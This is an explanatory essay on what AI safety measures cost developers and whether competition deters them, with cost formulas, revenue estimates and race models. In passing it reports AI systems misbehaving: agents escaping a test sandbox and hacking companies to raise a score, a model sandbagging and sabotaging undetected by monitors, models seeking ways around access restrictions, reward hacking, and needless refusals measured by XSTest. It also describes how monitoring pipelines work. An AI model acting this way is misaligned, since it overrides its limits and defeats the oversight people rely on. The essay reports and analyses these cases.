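# Costly AI Safety Measures and Whether Competition Deters Them

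## How frontier models are built, tested and released

Frontier developers, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, train AI models at or near the highest capability of the day. A developer can make its models safer by testing them for longer before selling them, keeping their reasoning in a form that people can read, using computing power to monitor what they do, delaying the next training run until it knows more, shelving a finished model, or guarding model files against professional thieves. The developer alone gives up the time, computing power, performance or revenue that such a measure requires, but much of the benefit goes to everyone, including rivals. Preventing a cyberattack, for example, protects far more people than the developer's own customers.

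More than 1,200 staff at these companies signed a 2026 petition, "Pacing the Frontier", which urges Washington to back an international framework for slowing AI development. The Axios article *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* reports the signatories' view that no single lab can slow down alone under "intense competitive pressure". In a prisoner's dilemma, each party does better by pressing on, whatever the others do, but all would gain if all held back. How well that describes a given safety measure depends partly on the stage of a model's life at which the measure applies. GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September 2026, is a good example because OpenAI documented its last months of development in unusual detail.

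### Pretraining and the weights

A modern AI model is a network of simple processing units in layers, with a number, called a weight, attached to each connection between them. Training repeatedly adjusts the weights to improve the network's output. In the first and largest stage, pretraining, the developer runs billions or trillions of examples of text and other material through the network. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), written by more than 100 experts, says that pretraining takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialized chips, and that developing a leading system from scratch costs hundreds of millions of dollars. Some releases avoid most of that cost by building on an earlier model, but OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026) describes Astra as neither a modification nor a fine-tune (a light retraining) of a previous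 model.

All this spending produces a set of numbers, the model's weights, that a computer can copy. Whoever copies them can run the model on other chips without having paid for the training or the safeguards. Some developers publish their weights on purpose. Nobody can recall these "open-weight" models, users can strip out their safeguards more easily, and the original developer cannot see what anyone does with them. A theft would have the same effects. Developers therefore have to protect the weights from the first saved copy for as long as any copy is worth stealing. OpenAI encrypted Astra's checkpoints, which are copies saved during training, and tightened the rules on who could access them.

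### Reinforcement learning and the chain of thought

Pretraining produces a base model that has broad knowledge but does not reliably follow instructions. The developer then trains it further, increasingly with reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts a task, a grader scores the attempt, and the training algorithm adjusts the weights to make high-scoring behavior more likely. The grader may rely on human preferences or on something a computer can check, such as whether a program passes its tests. If the model can score well without doing the task, training can reinforce that behavior too, which researchers call reward hacking.

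Developers also use reinforcement learning to make reasoning models, which write out a long text for themselves, called a chain of thought, before they answer or act. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* gives the example of a riddle about a thing that is dark in the morning, lives up high until it is ground and stays dry until it is drowned. A system without reasoning immediately gives the wrong answer, a sugar cube. A reasoning system considers a pencil, coffee beans and a candle in its chain of thought before it settles on the coffee bean. The extra writing uses computing power each time, but it greatly improves performance in mathematics, coding and science.

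The chain of thought also lets a person or a second program look for signs of cheating or concealment, although it may not reflect everything going on inside the network. Monitoring became harder with Astra. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety document that accompanied the release, reports tests in which researchers told the model to evade its monitors. Astra could underperform on purpose without detection, and it sometimes carried out sabotage tasks unnoticed. OpenAI's release announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, attributes the decline to the model's greater control over its written reasoning on simple tasks and its ability to solve problems in fewer written steps. A developer that wants readable reasoning has to protect it during training, possibly by accepting a less capable model for the same computing power.

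A scaling gate is a rule, applied between training runs, that a larger or longer run may not proceed until specified evidence of safety exists. OpenAI came close to applying one in the summer of 2026. On July 21 it revealed that its own AI agents (models that use software tools to carry out tasks by themselves) had escaped a locked testing environment and hacked into at least two companies, including the model-sharing platform Hugging Face, to try to score higher on a cybersecurity test. Astra was not involved. According to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), the company paused reinforcement learning on its latest models for two weeks and kept its largest planned run on hold for longer while it gathered evidence of alignment from smaller ones. Alignment here means that a system behaves as its makers intend and responds to human oversight. The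 large run restarted on August 28.

### Use inside the company

Developers use a model internally, mostly to write code, well before they sell it. Anthropic's staff had an early version of Claude Mythos Preview from February 24, 2026, six weeks before the company officially announced it on April 7. During that time, hardly anyone outside the company could have known what the model was doing or what it had access to.

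Some testing therefore has to come before internal use. Anthropic introduced a 24-hour window of alignment tests that Mythos Preview had to clear before staff could use it as an agent, according to *Section 4a*, an outside summary of part of the model's system card. OpenAI set up "blocking" evaluations for Astra, meaning that a bad result would stop the rollout, and followed them with a period of restricted use. The Astra models then worked under constant monitoring. Small detectors inspect the model's internal activity at every token (roughly, a word or part of a word) and pass anything suspicious to automated investigators, which use more computing power and read the model's actions and available reasoning. In the worst cases the system pages human staff, who are expected to pause the activity if they cannot rule out a real violation within 30 minutes. Such monitoring takes computing power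 whenever the model runs, whether in training, internal use or use by customers.

Those detectors are a modest application of interpretability, the research that tries to work out what a network is computing from its internals instead of its written output. *Section 4a* reports that such techniques regularly found internal representations of rule violation and concealment in Mythos Preview while it was doing something it should not, even when its written reasoning gave no sign of it. But the inner workings of models remain poorly understood, and detecting a pattern like "concealment" does not fully explain why the model acted. A stricter scaling gate might require such an explanation before the next run.

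### Dangerous-capability evaluations

A dangerous-capability evaluation tests whether a model could cause severe harm or help someone cause it, for example by building a biological weapon or breaking into critical computer systems. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, describes two common kinds. A relative assessment compares the new model with an older one the developer already judged safe to release. A bottleneck assessment tests for particular capabilities an attacker would need.

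OpenAI's cybersecurity evaluation of Astra shows how testing works and why it takes time. Under OpenAI's rules, a model reaches the "Critical" level if it can find unknown flaws in many well-defended real systems and turn them into working attacks without human help, or if it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on such targets given only a general goal. OpenAI first ran a standard benchmark, ExploitBench, on which Astra scored 100 percent and its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, scored 78.5 percent. A perfect score does not show how much further the ability goes, and those flaws might have been in Astra's training data. So OpenAI built a new test from 20 serious flaws in V8, the Chrome browser's JavaScript engine, all disclosed between June and August 2026. Astra scored 39 percent and Sol 5.5 percent. Experts then tested Astra against a hardened browser, and it built a chain of attacks that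 took over the host computer when the browser opened a file. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that by September 1 the company had concluded that Astra met the Critical threshold, the first of its models to do so.

Alignment evaluations test what a model does with its abilities. In one, OpenAI gave models extremely hard hacking tasks and planted a forbidden shortcut in the surrounding test software. Sol tried to use the shortcut 55.4 percent of the time at its highest reasoning effort, and Astra never did. In another, models encountered a warning or an access restriction during office work. Astra still looked for a way around it in 19 percent of trials, compared with 64 percent for Sol.

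These are good results, but how much they prove is uncertain. Models increasingly distinguish tests from real use, and performance in tests does not reliably predict what happens afterwards, a problem that the *International AI Safety Report 2026* calls the evaluation gap. OpenAI amended the system card six days after release to stress that an absence of observed failures does not establish reliability. Longer testing would take place after the model is ready and before customers have it, when each week of delay is most visibly a week of lost sales.

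### Safety frameworks, safeguards and release

A developer's response to a bad test result depends on its safety framework, the published policy that ties safeguards to what its models can do. According to *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, a company typically states in its policy how it will test for severe risks and which security measures, deployment limits and forms of accountability will follow. Companies began publishing these policies in September 2023, and METR counted twelve companies with one. Companies also revise them, and METR's *Published company policies* lists nine versions of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy. The policies are mostly voluntary, but California and the European Union have new legal requirements, and OpenAI (2026) published a separate document in May to show how its practices match them.

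Under OpenAI's framework, Astra's Critical rating required stronger safeguards both inside the company and before release. The company trained the model to refuse dangerous requests more often. Astra refused 91.5 percent of a set of attempts to trick it into helping with cyberattacks, compared with 59 percent for Sol. OpenAI also uses classifiers that screen for misuse, stricter limits for suspicious accounts, and a version of its internal monitor that can stop a customer's task partway through. It warned that these checks would sometimes interrupt customers' legitimate work, including the work of people who defend computer systems.

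Developers can release a model in stages and give some users more access than others. OpenAI released Astra to a limited set of organizations on September 3 and to paying users over the following days, but kept its most advanced hacking abilities for a small group of testers. Anthropic released one model in two versions. It sells Claude Fable 5 to everyone, with safeguards that block high-risk work in biology and cybersecurity, and gives Claude Mythos 5, with the relevant safeguards lifted, only to a few trusted partners. A developer can also withhold a finished model, but it has to decide before it publishes the weights, because it cannot take them back. If customers can reach a model only through the company's own servers, the company can still restrict or withdraw it after release.

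Updates follow quickly. Within four weeks, OpenAI had extended Astra's system card to cover two sister models, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, and a line of always-on agents that run on Astra. For each addition, OpenAI has to decide again how much new testing is needed.

### The developers and the pace of release

OpenAI and Anthropic have led for most of 2026, with Google third. Meta and SpaceX, which absorbed Elon Musk's company xAI, have spent heavily to join them. In China, DeepSeek, Alibaba and Moonshot AI publish strong open-weight models, which American labs and officials cite as a reason not to slow down alone. The gaps between the leading companies' models are small. In OpenAI's release table for Astra, Astra scores 61.2 points on a widely watched index of overall ability, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 scores 65.7 and a smaller Google model scores 58.7.

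Developers tend to release new models close together. OpenAI, Meta and xAI all released models in one week of July (Euronews, *OpenAI, Meta and xAI unleash flurry of new AI models this week*, 2026). The autumn was busier. Google's Gemini 4 took first place in late October, according to the Chinese news portal ifeng (凤凰网, *OpenAI、Claude新旗舰同日曝光*, 2026). On November 9, Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5.2 at prices 20 percent below those of OpenAI's Astra for ordinary use. Forlini (2026), in *Anthropic debuts updated Claude Fable and Mythos models*, called it the company's answer to Astra in a market where professionals readily switch to a cheaper model that performs as well. Within days, OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra, about ten weeks after the original Astra.

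On that schedule, a delay of a few weeks matters. An OpenAI spokesperson told Fortune (2026) that the pause after the Hugging Face incident, and the extra safety work that followed, had set Astra back "a certain number of weeks". In mid-August, while OpenAI's largest training run was still on hold, SpaceX released Grok 4.6, which scored about the same as the best model OpenAI was then selling, as Axios reported in *Musk and Zuck make AI comebacks* (2026). Musk promised the next version in three to four weeks.

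## What a safety measure costs and how to estimate it

The safety cost of a measure is the money, computing power, time, model performance and revenue a developer gives up to take it, beyond what it would have given up otherwise. If a company would have tested a new model for a week anyway to see whether it works, that week adds nothing to the safety cost, even if the tests reveal a danger.

Writers on AI usually call this cost the alignment tax, or sometimes the safety tax. The idea began as a claim about development time. In *Aligning an AGI adds significant development time* (2017), Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the first people to write at length about the dangers of advanced AI, imagined two projects with the same ideas and similar computing power. One takes every shortcut to build a superintelligence. The other builds an aligned system as fast as it can while keeping its chance of success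 above 25 percent. He proposed that the careful project would take longer by at least 50 percent or two years, whichever is less.

He argued for this mostly by analogy. NASA has written almost bug-free software for some projects, at about a hundred times the normal cost per line. Most of the cost of a rocket, he wrote, goes into keeping it from exploding. He also argued that people who do not fully understand what they are building cannot know in advance which part will fail, so they have to strengthen all of it, which takes longer than strengthening the one part that turns out to matter. The 50 percent is a guess from ordinary software projects, and it concerns a much harder task than any safety measure now in use. But his reasoning shows why it is easy to underestimate how much time a safety measure will add, because people tend to plan for the difficulties they can already see.

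The word "tax" came from Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher. Wiktionary's *alignment tax* entry traces it to a talk he gave in August 2019, in which he credited the idea to Yudkowsky. He used it for the gap between an AI that robustly tries to do what its user wants and one that is as competent as possible, which he called "that cost that I incur if I insist on alignment". According to the EA Forum's entry on the term, he saw two ways to deal with the tax. Developers can find the will to pay it, alone or by agreement with each other, or researchers can reduce it. LessWrong's entry describes the two extremes. If the tax is zero, nobody has a reason to release the unaligned system. If aligning a system would eliminate all of its performance, the only choice is between an unaligned system and none.

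### Leike's three taxes

Jan Leike, then an alignment researcher at OpenAI, made the term "alignment tax" more useful by dividing it into three kinds in *Distinguishing three alignment taxes*, which appeared on the discussion site LessWrong in January 2023. A performance tax is the ability a model loses compared with an unaligned version of itself. A development tax is the effort and expense of aligning the model, such as researchers' time, computing power and pay for the people who rate its answers. A time-to-deployment tax is the calendar time it takes to turn a pretrained model into one aligned enough to release.

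Leike could roughly estimate all three because OpenAI had recently incurred them in building InstructGPT, a version of GPT-3 trained on human feedback to follow instructions. The first version did worse than GPT-3 on some tests of question answering and translation, but mixing pretraining data back into the later training recovered most of the loss. Leike guessed that the whole effort had cost 5 to 20 percent as much as developing GPT-3. It took about nine months. By the time he wrote, his team could reuse much of the data and code and produce a fairly good model in three months.

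A loss on a benchmark is hard to turn into dollars, so Leike proposed measuring the tax as the extra computing power the aligned model needs, when it runs, to match the unaligned one. If the developer always has to generate two answers and keep the better one, the tax is 100 percent. Leike puts the tax at 40 percent if the developer needs four answers on a tenth of its tasks, but the extra is 30 percent because those tasks would have needed one answer anyway. Researchers measure the monitorability tax in a similar way, as the extra computing power needed to get the same capability from a model whose reasoning is easier to monitor.

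Benchmarks can also miss the part of the tax that customers notice most, since a model that refuses harmless requests may still score well on mathematics. *Who Pays More for Safety?* (2026) uses XSTest, a set of prompts that tests for needless refusals, to compare ordinary open-weight models with versions that lack the safety training. Google's Gemma 3 refused 15 percent of one group of prompts in English and 21 percent in Vietnamese, while its unaligned version refused 1 percent in each language. Meta's Llama 3.3 refused 7 percent in English, slightly less than its unaligned version. The measured tax therefore depends on which model and language a developer tests.

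The effect of a safety tax also depends on the spending it applies to. Leike gives the example of a developer that uses AI to do alignment research for its next model. Suppose the computing power for this research would normally cost 1 percent as much as developing the model. If safety measures make the AI so inefficient that it needs eleven times the computing power, a 1,000 percent tax, the research would cost 11 percent as much as developing the model. That might be acceptable for research that no customer is waiting for. Leike thought that even a 10 percent performance tax might be prohibitive for a model on sale, because business customers can easily switch to a competitor.

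Two more costs should be listed separately from Leike's three. Some measures reduce revenue without making the model worse. A developer that shelves a finished model, or sells it only to a few trusted partners, has paid for all of its abilities but earns little from them. Safety measures can also cause a developer to lose its lead over rivals, which may matter to it even when it loses no sales.

### A formula and an invented developer

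A simple formula covers most of this:

safety cost = computing power diverted + performance lost + (weeks of delay × value of a week)

A developer can estimate a safety measure's cost by adding three terms. The first is what the developer spends on things like monitors and tests. The second is Leike's performance tax, measured either as the computing power needed to recover the lost performance or as the sales lost without it, but never both. The third is the delay in weeks multiplied by the value of a week, which is what the developer permanently loses by being one week late. An exact estimate would also include salaries and engineering.

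The developer and figures in this example are invented. The developer spends $10 billion a year running its models, and monitoring all of that use adds 20 percent, or $2 billion a year. Safety training has also made the model slightly worse at programming, so on 5 percent of tasks the developer generates two answers and keeps the better one, which adds another 5 percent, or $0.5 billion a year. Finally, a safety check delays the next model by two weeks, the length of OpenAI's pause in reinforcement learning in the summer of 2026. The new model would bring in $0.5 billion a week more than the old one, so the delay defers $1 billion in revenue.

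These figures don't add up to a single $3.5 billion cost of safety, because $2.5 billion recurs every year and the rest occurs once per delay. More importantly, the $1 billion is delayed revenue, and the company loses only the part from customers who went to a rival during those two weeks and did not return.

Anthropic's S-1, the prospectus it filed in October 2026 before selling shares to the public, allows a rough check on whether these amounts are realistic. *AI: Anthropic's S-1* (Parekh, 2026) reports that the company took in $11.6 billion in the second quarter of 2026 and showed investors a figure of $16.8 billion for the third. The growth between the two quarters, $0.4 billion a week, is a better guide to the cost of a week's delay than the full third-quarter figure, which is about $1.3 billion a week. The full figure is far too high because a company that holds back a new model still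 sells its old ones.

Even $0.4 billion is hard to attribute to any one model. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, blames that quarter's slower growth on Claude Fable's data-retention issues, customers' dislike of three versions of Anthropic's Opus model, and the strength of OpenAI's Astra. He also mentions claims that customers use less AI in the summer quarter. With this many possible causes, an outsider cannot work out how much any single decision cost.

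Revenue is also more than profit, though for AI companies the difference may be smaller than it looks. Downing (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D*, reports that Anthropic's computing bill for the first half of 2026 was $8.9 billion, and that less than a third of it went on serving customers. Revenue in the same six months was $16.3 billion. Serving customers therefore cost less than 19 cents in computing per dollar of sales, and a company in that position loses most of the value of any sale that goes to a rival.

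### Where estimates go wrong

Counting deferred revenue as lost is probably the most common mistake, and it is harder to correct than it sounds. In the invented case, the loss depends on how many customers leave and how long they stay away. The table shows how much of its $0.5 billion in weekly revenue the developer would lose.

| Share of the new model's revenue that moves to rivals | Away for 4 weeks | Away for 26 weeks | Away for a year |
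|---|---|---|---|
| 1 percent | $20 million | $130 million | $260 million |
| 5 percent | $100 million | $650 million | $1.3 billion |
| 10 percent | $200 million | $1.3 billion | $2.6 billion |

Most of these amounts are well below $1 billion. But if a tenth of the revenue goes to competitors for half a year, the developer loses more than the delay deferred. Leike worried about how easily customers can switch, but this also lets them return quickly once the better model arrives, so it should make the first column more likely than the last. Large companies that rebuild their software around a rival's agents would be harder to win back.

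Sales are deferred rather than lost only if the model's time on the market shifts along with its launch. Suppose a successor is due ten weeks after the planned launch, about the gap between Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra. If the successor's date is fixed, a two-week delay permanently cuts the model's sales from ten weeks to eight. If the successor slips by two weeks as well, the model gets its full ten weeks and the cost passes to the next launch.

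Another mistake is to count the full length of tests that overlap with other launch work. Suppose the hypothetical developer needs three weeks to test a model for dangerous abilities and two weeks to set up servers, agree prices and write documentation. If it does both at once, testing delays the launch by one week. Multiplying all three weeks by $0.5 billion would overstate the deferred revenue threefold. Tests delay a launch only while everything else is ready. Some safety work does hold up the work that follows it. Leike lists seven steps in the alignment training of his day, from collecting prompts to human evaluation, most of which could not start until the previous one had finished.

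The cost of idle chips is easy to overlook because the developer has already paid for them. *Anthropic's S-1, by the numbers* (Tully, 2026) reports that Anthropic has signed infrastructure contracts worth $630 billion and must pay for 70 percent of that whether or not it uses the capacity. Parekh describes one arrangement in which Anthropic leases Google-designed chips for five years for about $161 billion, or roughly $0.6 billion a week if the payments were even. A pause that idled those chips would waste that much every week, and an estimate that counted only delayed sales would miss it.

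The waste is much smaller if the chips have other work, as some of OpenAI's did while its largest training run was on hold. The developer then gives up the difference in value between the run it planned and the work it did instead. Similarly, a monitor that runs on spare capacity at night costs almost nothing, whatever the list price.

When every chip is in use, the market price of computing power understates the cost of a safety measure. The hypothetical developer could run its monitors by buying $2 billion of extra computing power, if any were for sale. Otherwise, it would have to fit the monitors into its existing $10 billion of computing power and run its models about a sixth less. At Anthropic's ratio of sales to serving costs, this would mean giving up about $9 billion in revenue if all the lost use came from customers. A sensible company would instead take the chips from research first,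 where Anthropic spends most of its computing budget. This would slow progress on the next model rather than reduce sales, but the cost would still exceed $2 billion if the research was worth more than it cost.

Engineering costs cause a different confusion because a developer often pays them only once. If the invented company spends $300 million building its monitoring system and uses it for three years, the annual cost is $100 million. Leike's nine months for InstructGPT were largely one-off work, since the next model took three. He added that most of the development cost did not depend on the model's size, so it is a smaller share of the total for a larger model. But he also warned that a finished system may not last, because techniques that align today's models will stop working at some point, particularly once models do work that people struggle to judge. The developer then has to build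 again, so part of what looked like a one-off cost recurs at long intervals.

Finally, some safety measures can improve a model's performance. *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment* (Askell et al., 2021), an early Anthropic paper, compared language models' results on programming tests with and without a prompt telling them to be helpful, honest and harmless. Small models did significantly worse with the prompt, but models with 13 billion and 52 billion weights did noticeably better. On another set of tests, the prompt slightly lowered performance at every size.

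InstructGPT is a stronger case. People who compared answers to real users' prompts preferred, on average, those from an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion weights to those from the original GPT-3, which had 175 billion. Aligning the model had helped customers more than making it over a hundred times larger. Leike called this a negative tax, but noted that the comparison left out content restrictions and other safeguards, which can make a model less useful.

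The safety measures most likely to pay for themselves are those a developer would probably take anyway, so their returns are weak evidence about the returns on other measures. Customers want to buy models that follow instructions. They may also want a coding agent that does not delete their files, and a developer that tests for this is improving its product. Few customers will pay more because a model has passed a test of whether it helps people make biological weapons.

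### Alexander's estimate

The best-known attempt to put a single figure on the cost of safety testing is in the blogger Scott Alexander's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* (November 2025), which considers what that year's AI safety bills would cost the largest American developers. The bills, including California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act, would require the companies to publish a safety policy, protect whistleblowers, and test whether their models could help cause mass casualties.

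Alexander based his estimate on what such testing already cost. He put the yearly budgets of two nonprofit evaluators, METR and Apollo Research, at $5 million and $15 million. Companies pay higher salaries than nonprofits, so he assumed OpenAI would spend $25 million to do the same work itself. He expected GPT-6 to cost $25 billion to $75 billion to train. At the lower end, testing would add 0.1% to the cost of training.

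Alexander then asked people who worked at AI companies whether this estimate seemed right. They said most of the cost would come from complexity, staff and delay, and suggested a figure ten times higher, or 1 percent of training costs. He added perhaps another 1 percent for the next round of demands, which he expected to include outside audits and a way to check where chips are.

Alexander's $25 billion training cost looks too high in light of the 2026 figures, at least for one leading developer. Anthropic's entire computing bill for the first half of the year was $8.9 billion, so it cannot have spent $25 billion on a single model in those months. OpenAI may have spent more. A lower training cost makes testing a larger share, but a year's testing budget covers several models, so it should be compared with a year's spending rather than the cost of one model. At the pace of early 2026, Anthropic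 would spend roughly $9 billion to $18 billion a year on computing power for research and development. Alexander's $25 million for testing is 0.14 to 0.28 percent of that, which is up to three times the one-thousandth he estimated but still tiny.

The estimate is weakest on delay. One percent of $25 billion to $75 billion is $250 million to $750 million. Suppose a week's delay holds back $0.4 billion in revenue, as Anthropic's growth suggests, and the whole 1 percent goes on delay rather than staff or complexity. That would cover four to thirteen days if the developer never recovers the late revenue, or six to nineteen weeks if it recovers nine-tenths of it. So Alexander's contacts could easily have been right about a testing requirement that adds a few days, and badly wrong about one that holds back a model for a month while customers leave. Their 1 percent was a judgment, and he did not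 say how much delay they had in mind.

Alexander's estimate also covers only the bills he was considering. It leaves out larger costs, such as those of pausing a training run, shelving a model, or running the hypothetical developer's monitoring program. That monitoring, at $2 billion a year, would alone come to 3 to 8 percent of his figure for training cost. He did discuss a pause, but only as something its advocates want both countries to do together under a treaty.

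His conclusion was about China, and in that case his own numbers support it well. He estimated that the United States had ten times as much computing power as China, and that this was worth a lead of one to two years. Adding 2 percent to the cost of training would cut the advantage from 10 times to about 9.8. If the lead is proportional to the logarithm of the advantage, the simplest reading of his conversion, it would shrink by three to six days. A measure that took a fifth of all computing power would shorten the lead by five to ten weeks, still a small part of a year.

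American developers have no such margin over each other. A delay of three to six days could have decided whether OpenAI or Anthropic released its new flagship first in November 2026.

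## When competition can be said to deter a safety measure

Competition deters a safety measure when the developer would have taken it, or taken it more fully, if no rival could have gained from its caution. Nobody can observe that hypothetical case, but we can reason about it by imagining the same company with the same staff, chips, knowledge and beliefs, under the same laws, except that the customers and investors it would lose by being careful have nobody else to go to. If the company would still have skipped the measure, the reason was something other than competition.

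Most measures can be carried out to different degrees, which is why the definition includes "more fully". If a company tests a model for two weeks but would have tested it for six without rivals, competition has deterred four weeks of testing, even though the company can truthfully announce that it tested the model.

### Other reasons for skipping a measure

Some measures are missing because nobody knows how to carry them out. Curi, Mills and Fried (2026), in *OpenAI is begging for someone to slow the AI race*, quote OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, who believes that no lab has solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling at full speed for much longer. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, wrote that the company has no plan yet for aligning a superintelligence. Both companies would lack a solution even without rivals, but they could wait until they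 had one, and competition may well be why they aren't waiting.

A developer may also reject a measure because it doubts the measure helps. In October 2024, Anthropic stopped treating a model's ability to copy itself and survive on its own as an automatic trigger for stronger safeguards. According to the changelog in its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the company no longer thought that such abilities, at the levels it had first considered, required those safeguards. If that belief was sincere, Anthropic would have made the same decision without rivals.

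Shortages of time, staff or chips are harder to classify. Anthropic's prospectus warns that its models could develop too quickly for the company to put adequate safety measures in place, according to Ortutay (2026), in *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include possible harms from runaway AI*. Anthropic would then be short of time, but it largely sets its own pace, and it may set a fast one because of its rivals. Competition is also to blame for a shortage of staff or chips if a company had them but put them on a product launch because a rival was about to launch. It is not to blame if the company could not get them at any price.

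Governments can forbid a safety measure or demand that a company drop one. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*, reports that in February President Trump said he had directed federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology, after the company refused to allow every legal use of its models, including fully autonomous weapons and mass surveillance of people in the United States. If Anthropic had given in, the direct cause would have been pressure from a powerful customer rather than competition. But governments are sometimes motivated by rivalry with other countries. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, for example, said in September that the United States cannot pause because China won't.

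### Whether a monopolist would hurry too

A company with no rivals still has a reason to hurry, since it would rather have its income sooner. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) uses a mathematical model to separate this motive from competition. In the model, three labs progress from AI that automates the programming of AI to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. Each lab chooses how much of its computing power to devote to capability research. A catastrophe at any lab wipes out the value of all three. Arriving early improves a lab's odds of winning a commercial prize but doesn't guarantee it.

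Waiting is useful in this model because safety knowledge builds up over time. But a month's delay costs a lab 0.25 percent of its expected payoff because income comes later, and another 2.5 percent because its odds of the prize get worse. And since it is one of three labs, its delay removes only a third of the danger that a delay by all three would remove. So the lab waits only if a month's delay by everyone would lower the cumulative hazard (the monthly danger of catastrophe, added up over the whole period) by at least 3 × 2.75 percent, or about 8.3 percent. In general the hurdle is

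N × r + κ × (N − 1) × π

where N is the number of labs, r the monthly discount rate, κ how much an early arrival improves the odds, and π the prize's share of the industry's final value. Gan uses 3, 0.25 percent, 0.075 and 0.5.

With a single lab, the hurdle consists only of r and falls to 0.25 percent. Three labs bound by a common rule face the same hurdle, and in Gan's calculation they take 69 months to complete a transition that racing labs finish in 18. A monopolist in this model therefore hurries a little, but far less than a racing lab.

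In Gan's model, the counterfactual test corresponds to setting κ to zero, so that the other labs still exist but cannot gain from anyone's delay. The transition then takes 55 months, and the probability of catastrophe falls from 75 percent to 12 percent, compared with 6 percent under the common rule. By this measure, the contest for the prize accounts for about 91 percent of the extra risk from racing. If each lab is first made to count all the danger that its own research adds, and the contest is removed afterwards, the contest accounts for only 39 percent. The two causes multiply each other, so the contest's share depends on which cause is removed first, and neither figure is the single correct one.

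Neither number is a measurement. Gan assumed that racing labs put half their computing power into capability research, then chose κ to produce that result. The 75 percent comes from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. With a 25 percent chance of catastrophe at full speed, competition's share of the haste drops to 69 percent when competition is counted first. The warning against asking what fraction of the industry's haste comes from competition still holds under these changes. Evidence can show, however, whether a particular company would have taken a particular measure without rivals.

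### The argument in four premises

*The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (2019) describes the usual worry. One company speeds up by spending less on safety, which improves its expected place in the race. The others cut their own spending to keep up, and this can continue until winning is barely worth it. Applied to a single measure, the argument has four premises:

1. The measure costs the developer that takes it.
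2. Rivals will not bear the same cost.
3. The cost therefore turns into lost position, such as customers or a technical lead.
4. The developer weighs that loss above its own share of the safety gain.

The best objection to the premise about cost is that costs fall, as those of alignment training did after InstructGPT, but lower costs do not always lead to more safety. *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI* (2023) presents a model in which cheaper computing power can raise or lower safety, depending on whether additional computing power improves safety or performance faster. In Gan's model, labs respond to any safety improvement by speeding up, which offsets part of the gain. When safety research becomes 25 percent more productive, the risk would fall from 75 to 63 percent if the labs kept their old speed, but because they speed up, it falls only to 66 percent.

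Rivals may have to bear the same cost if customers demand reliability from every supplier. An analyst interviewed in Morningstar's *Anthropic’s IPO will be huge—and risky* expects failures by AI agents to damage business customers' trust, which gives all developers a reason to prevent them. That reason applies only to failures that customers notice.

Governments and industry agreements can also spread the burden of safety measures across labs. In September 2026, six AI and chip companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, committing to the same kinds of safety controls and audits. But the accord sets no penalties and no limit on speed, so when one lab delays a model, its rivals don't have to delay theirs. Gan finds that rivals' response depends on the size of the prize. With three labs, rivals slow down if the prize is worth more than three times what each surviving lab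 keeps anyway, and speed up if it is worth less.

Whether a costly safety measure makes a developer lose its position depends on how far ahead it is. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* warns that a company that delays a release for more testing may lose market share to less cautious competitors. A company with a year's lead could delay a month and still be first. American developers may have such a lead over China, but not over each other. Even without a lead, a short delay may do little harm to a developer's position. With Gan's figures, a lab level with two rivals has a 33.3 percent chance of the prize. Falling half a month behind lowers that to 32.5 percent, and falling a year behind lowers it to 17 percent.

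A lead also affects what rivals do. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), pairs of participants repeatedly chose between safe and unsafe development, and those who fell behind chose the unsafe option more often. A two-player game is very different from a company with a safety team and a board, but if the result carries over, the leader's caution is safest when its rivals do not feel that they are losing.

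The premise that a developer gets only part of the gain from a safety measure rests on most victims of an AI disaster being outsiders. The obvious objection is that liability and damage to its reputation make the developer bear some of that harm. One expert quoted in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a survey of 272 specialists, said that developers will want to avoid "an AI Three Mile Island" and the backlash that would follow. Anthropic is also a public benefit corporation and, according to its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), must balance its stockholders' financial interests against the interests of the people its conduct affects.

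I find this objection convincing for ordinary accidents and much less so for catastrophes.

A company can lose no more than it is worth, so beyond that point a larger disaster costs it nothing more. Insurance could help, and *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) proposes that governments require it so that insurers enforce minimum safeguards. But Nolan reports that Anthropic warns in its prospectus that the whole insurance industry may lack the capacity to cover a catastrophic AI incident.

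### Five grades of evidence

The four premises explain how competition could deter a measure, but not whether it did in a given case. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) likewise says that the effects of competitive pressure have to be established in the setting under discussion. The evidence on whether competition deterred a particular measure falls into one of five grades.

Evidence is *documented* when the developer itself gives competition as the reason. Anthropic did this when it rewrote its policy in 2026 and cited a "collective action problem".

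Deterrence is *reported* when insiders or testers give competition as the reason. The researcher Jacob Coxon left Anthropic in September 2026 and accused it and OpenAI of "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence". According to The State of AI, Coxon also described the safety work at Anthropic as sincere but hard to protect when competitors are moving. This testimony is about the general pace, so it is weaker evidence about any one measure. Complaints about shortened testing windows are more specific.

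Deterrence is *inferred* when the case rests on timing or comparison. On May 14, 2025, Anthropic narrowed one of its security standards so that it no longer covered sophisticated insiders. Eight days later, the company announced that it was applying the standard. The timing suggests that Anthropic loosened a rule it would soon have to meet. Anthropic said the dangers in question did not depend much on theft by employees. Even if critics are right that Anthropic rushed the change, the dates alone cannot show that a rival caused it.

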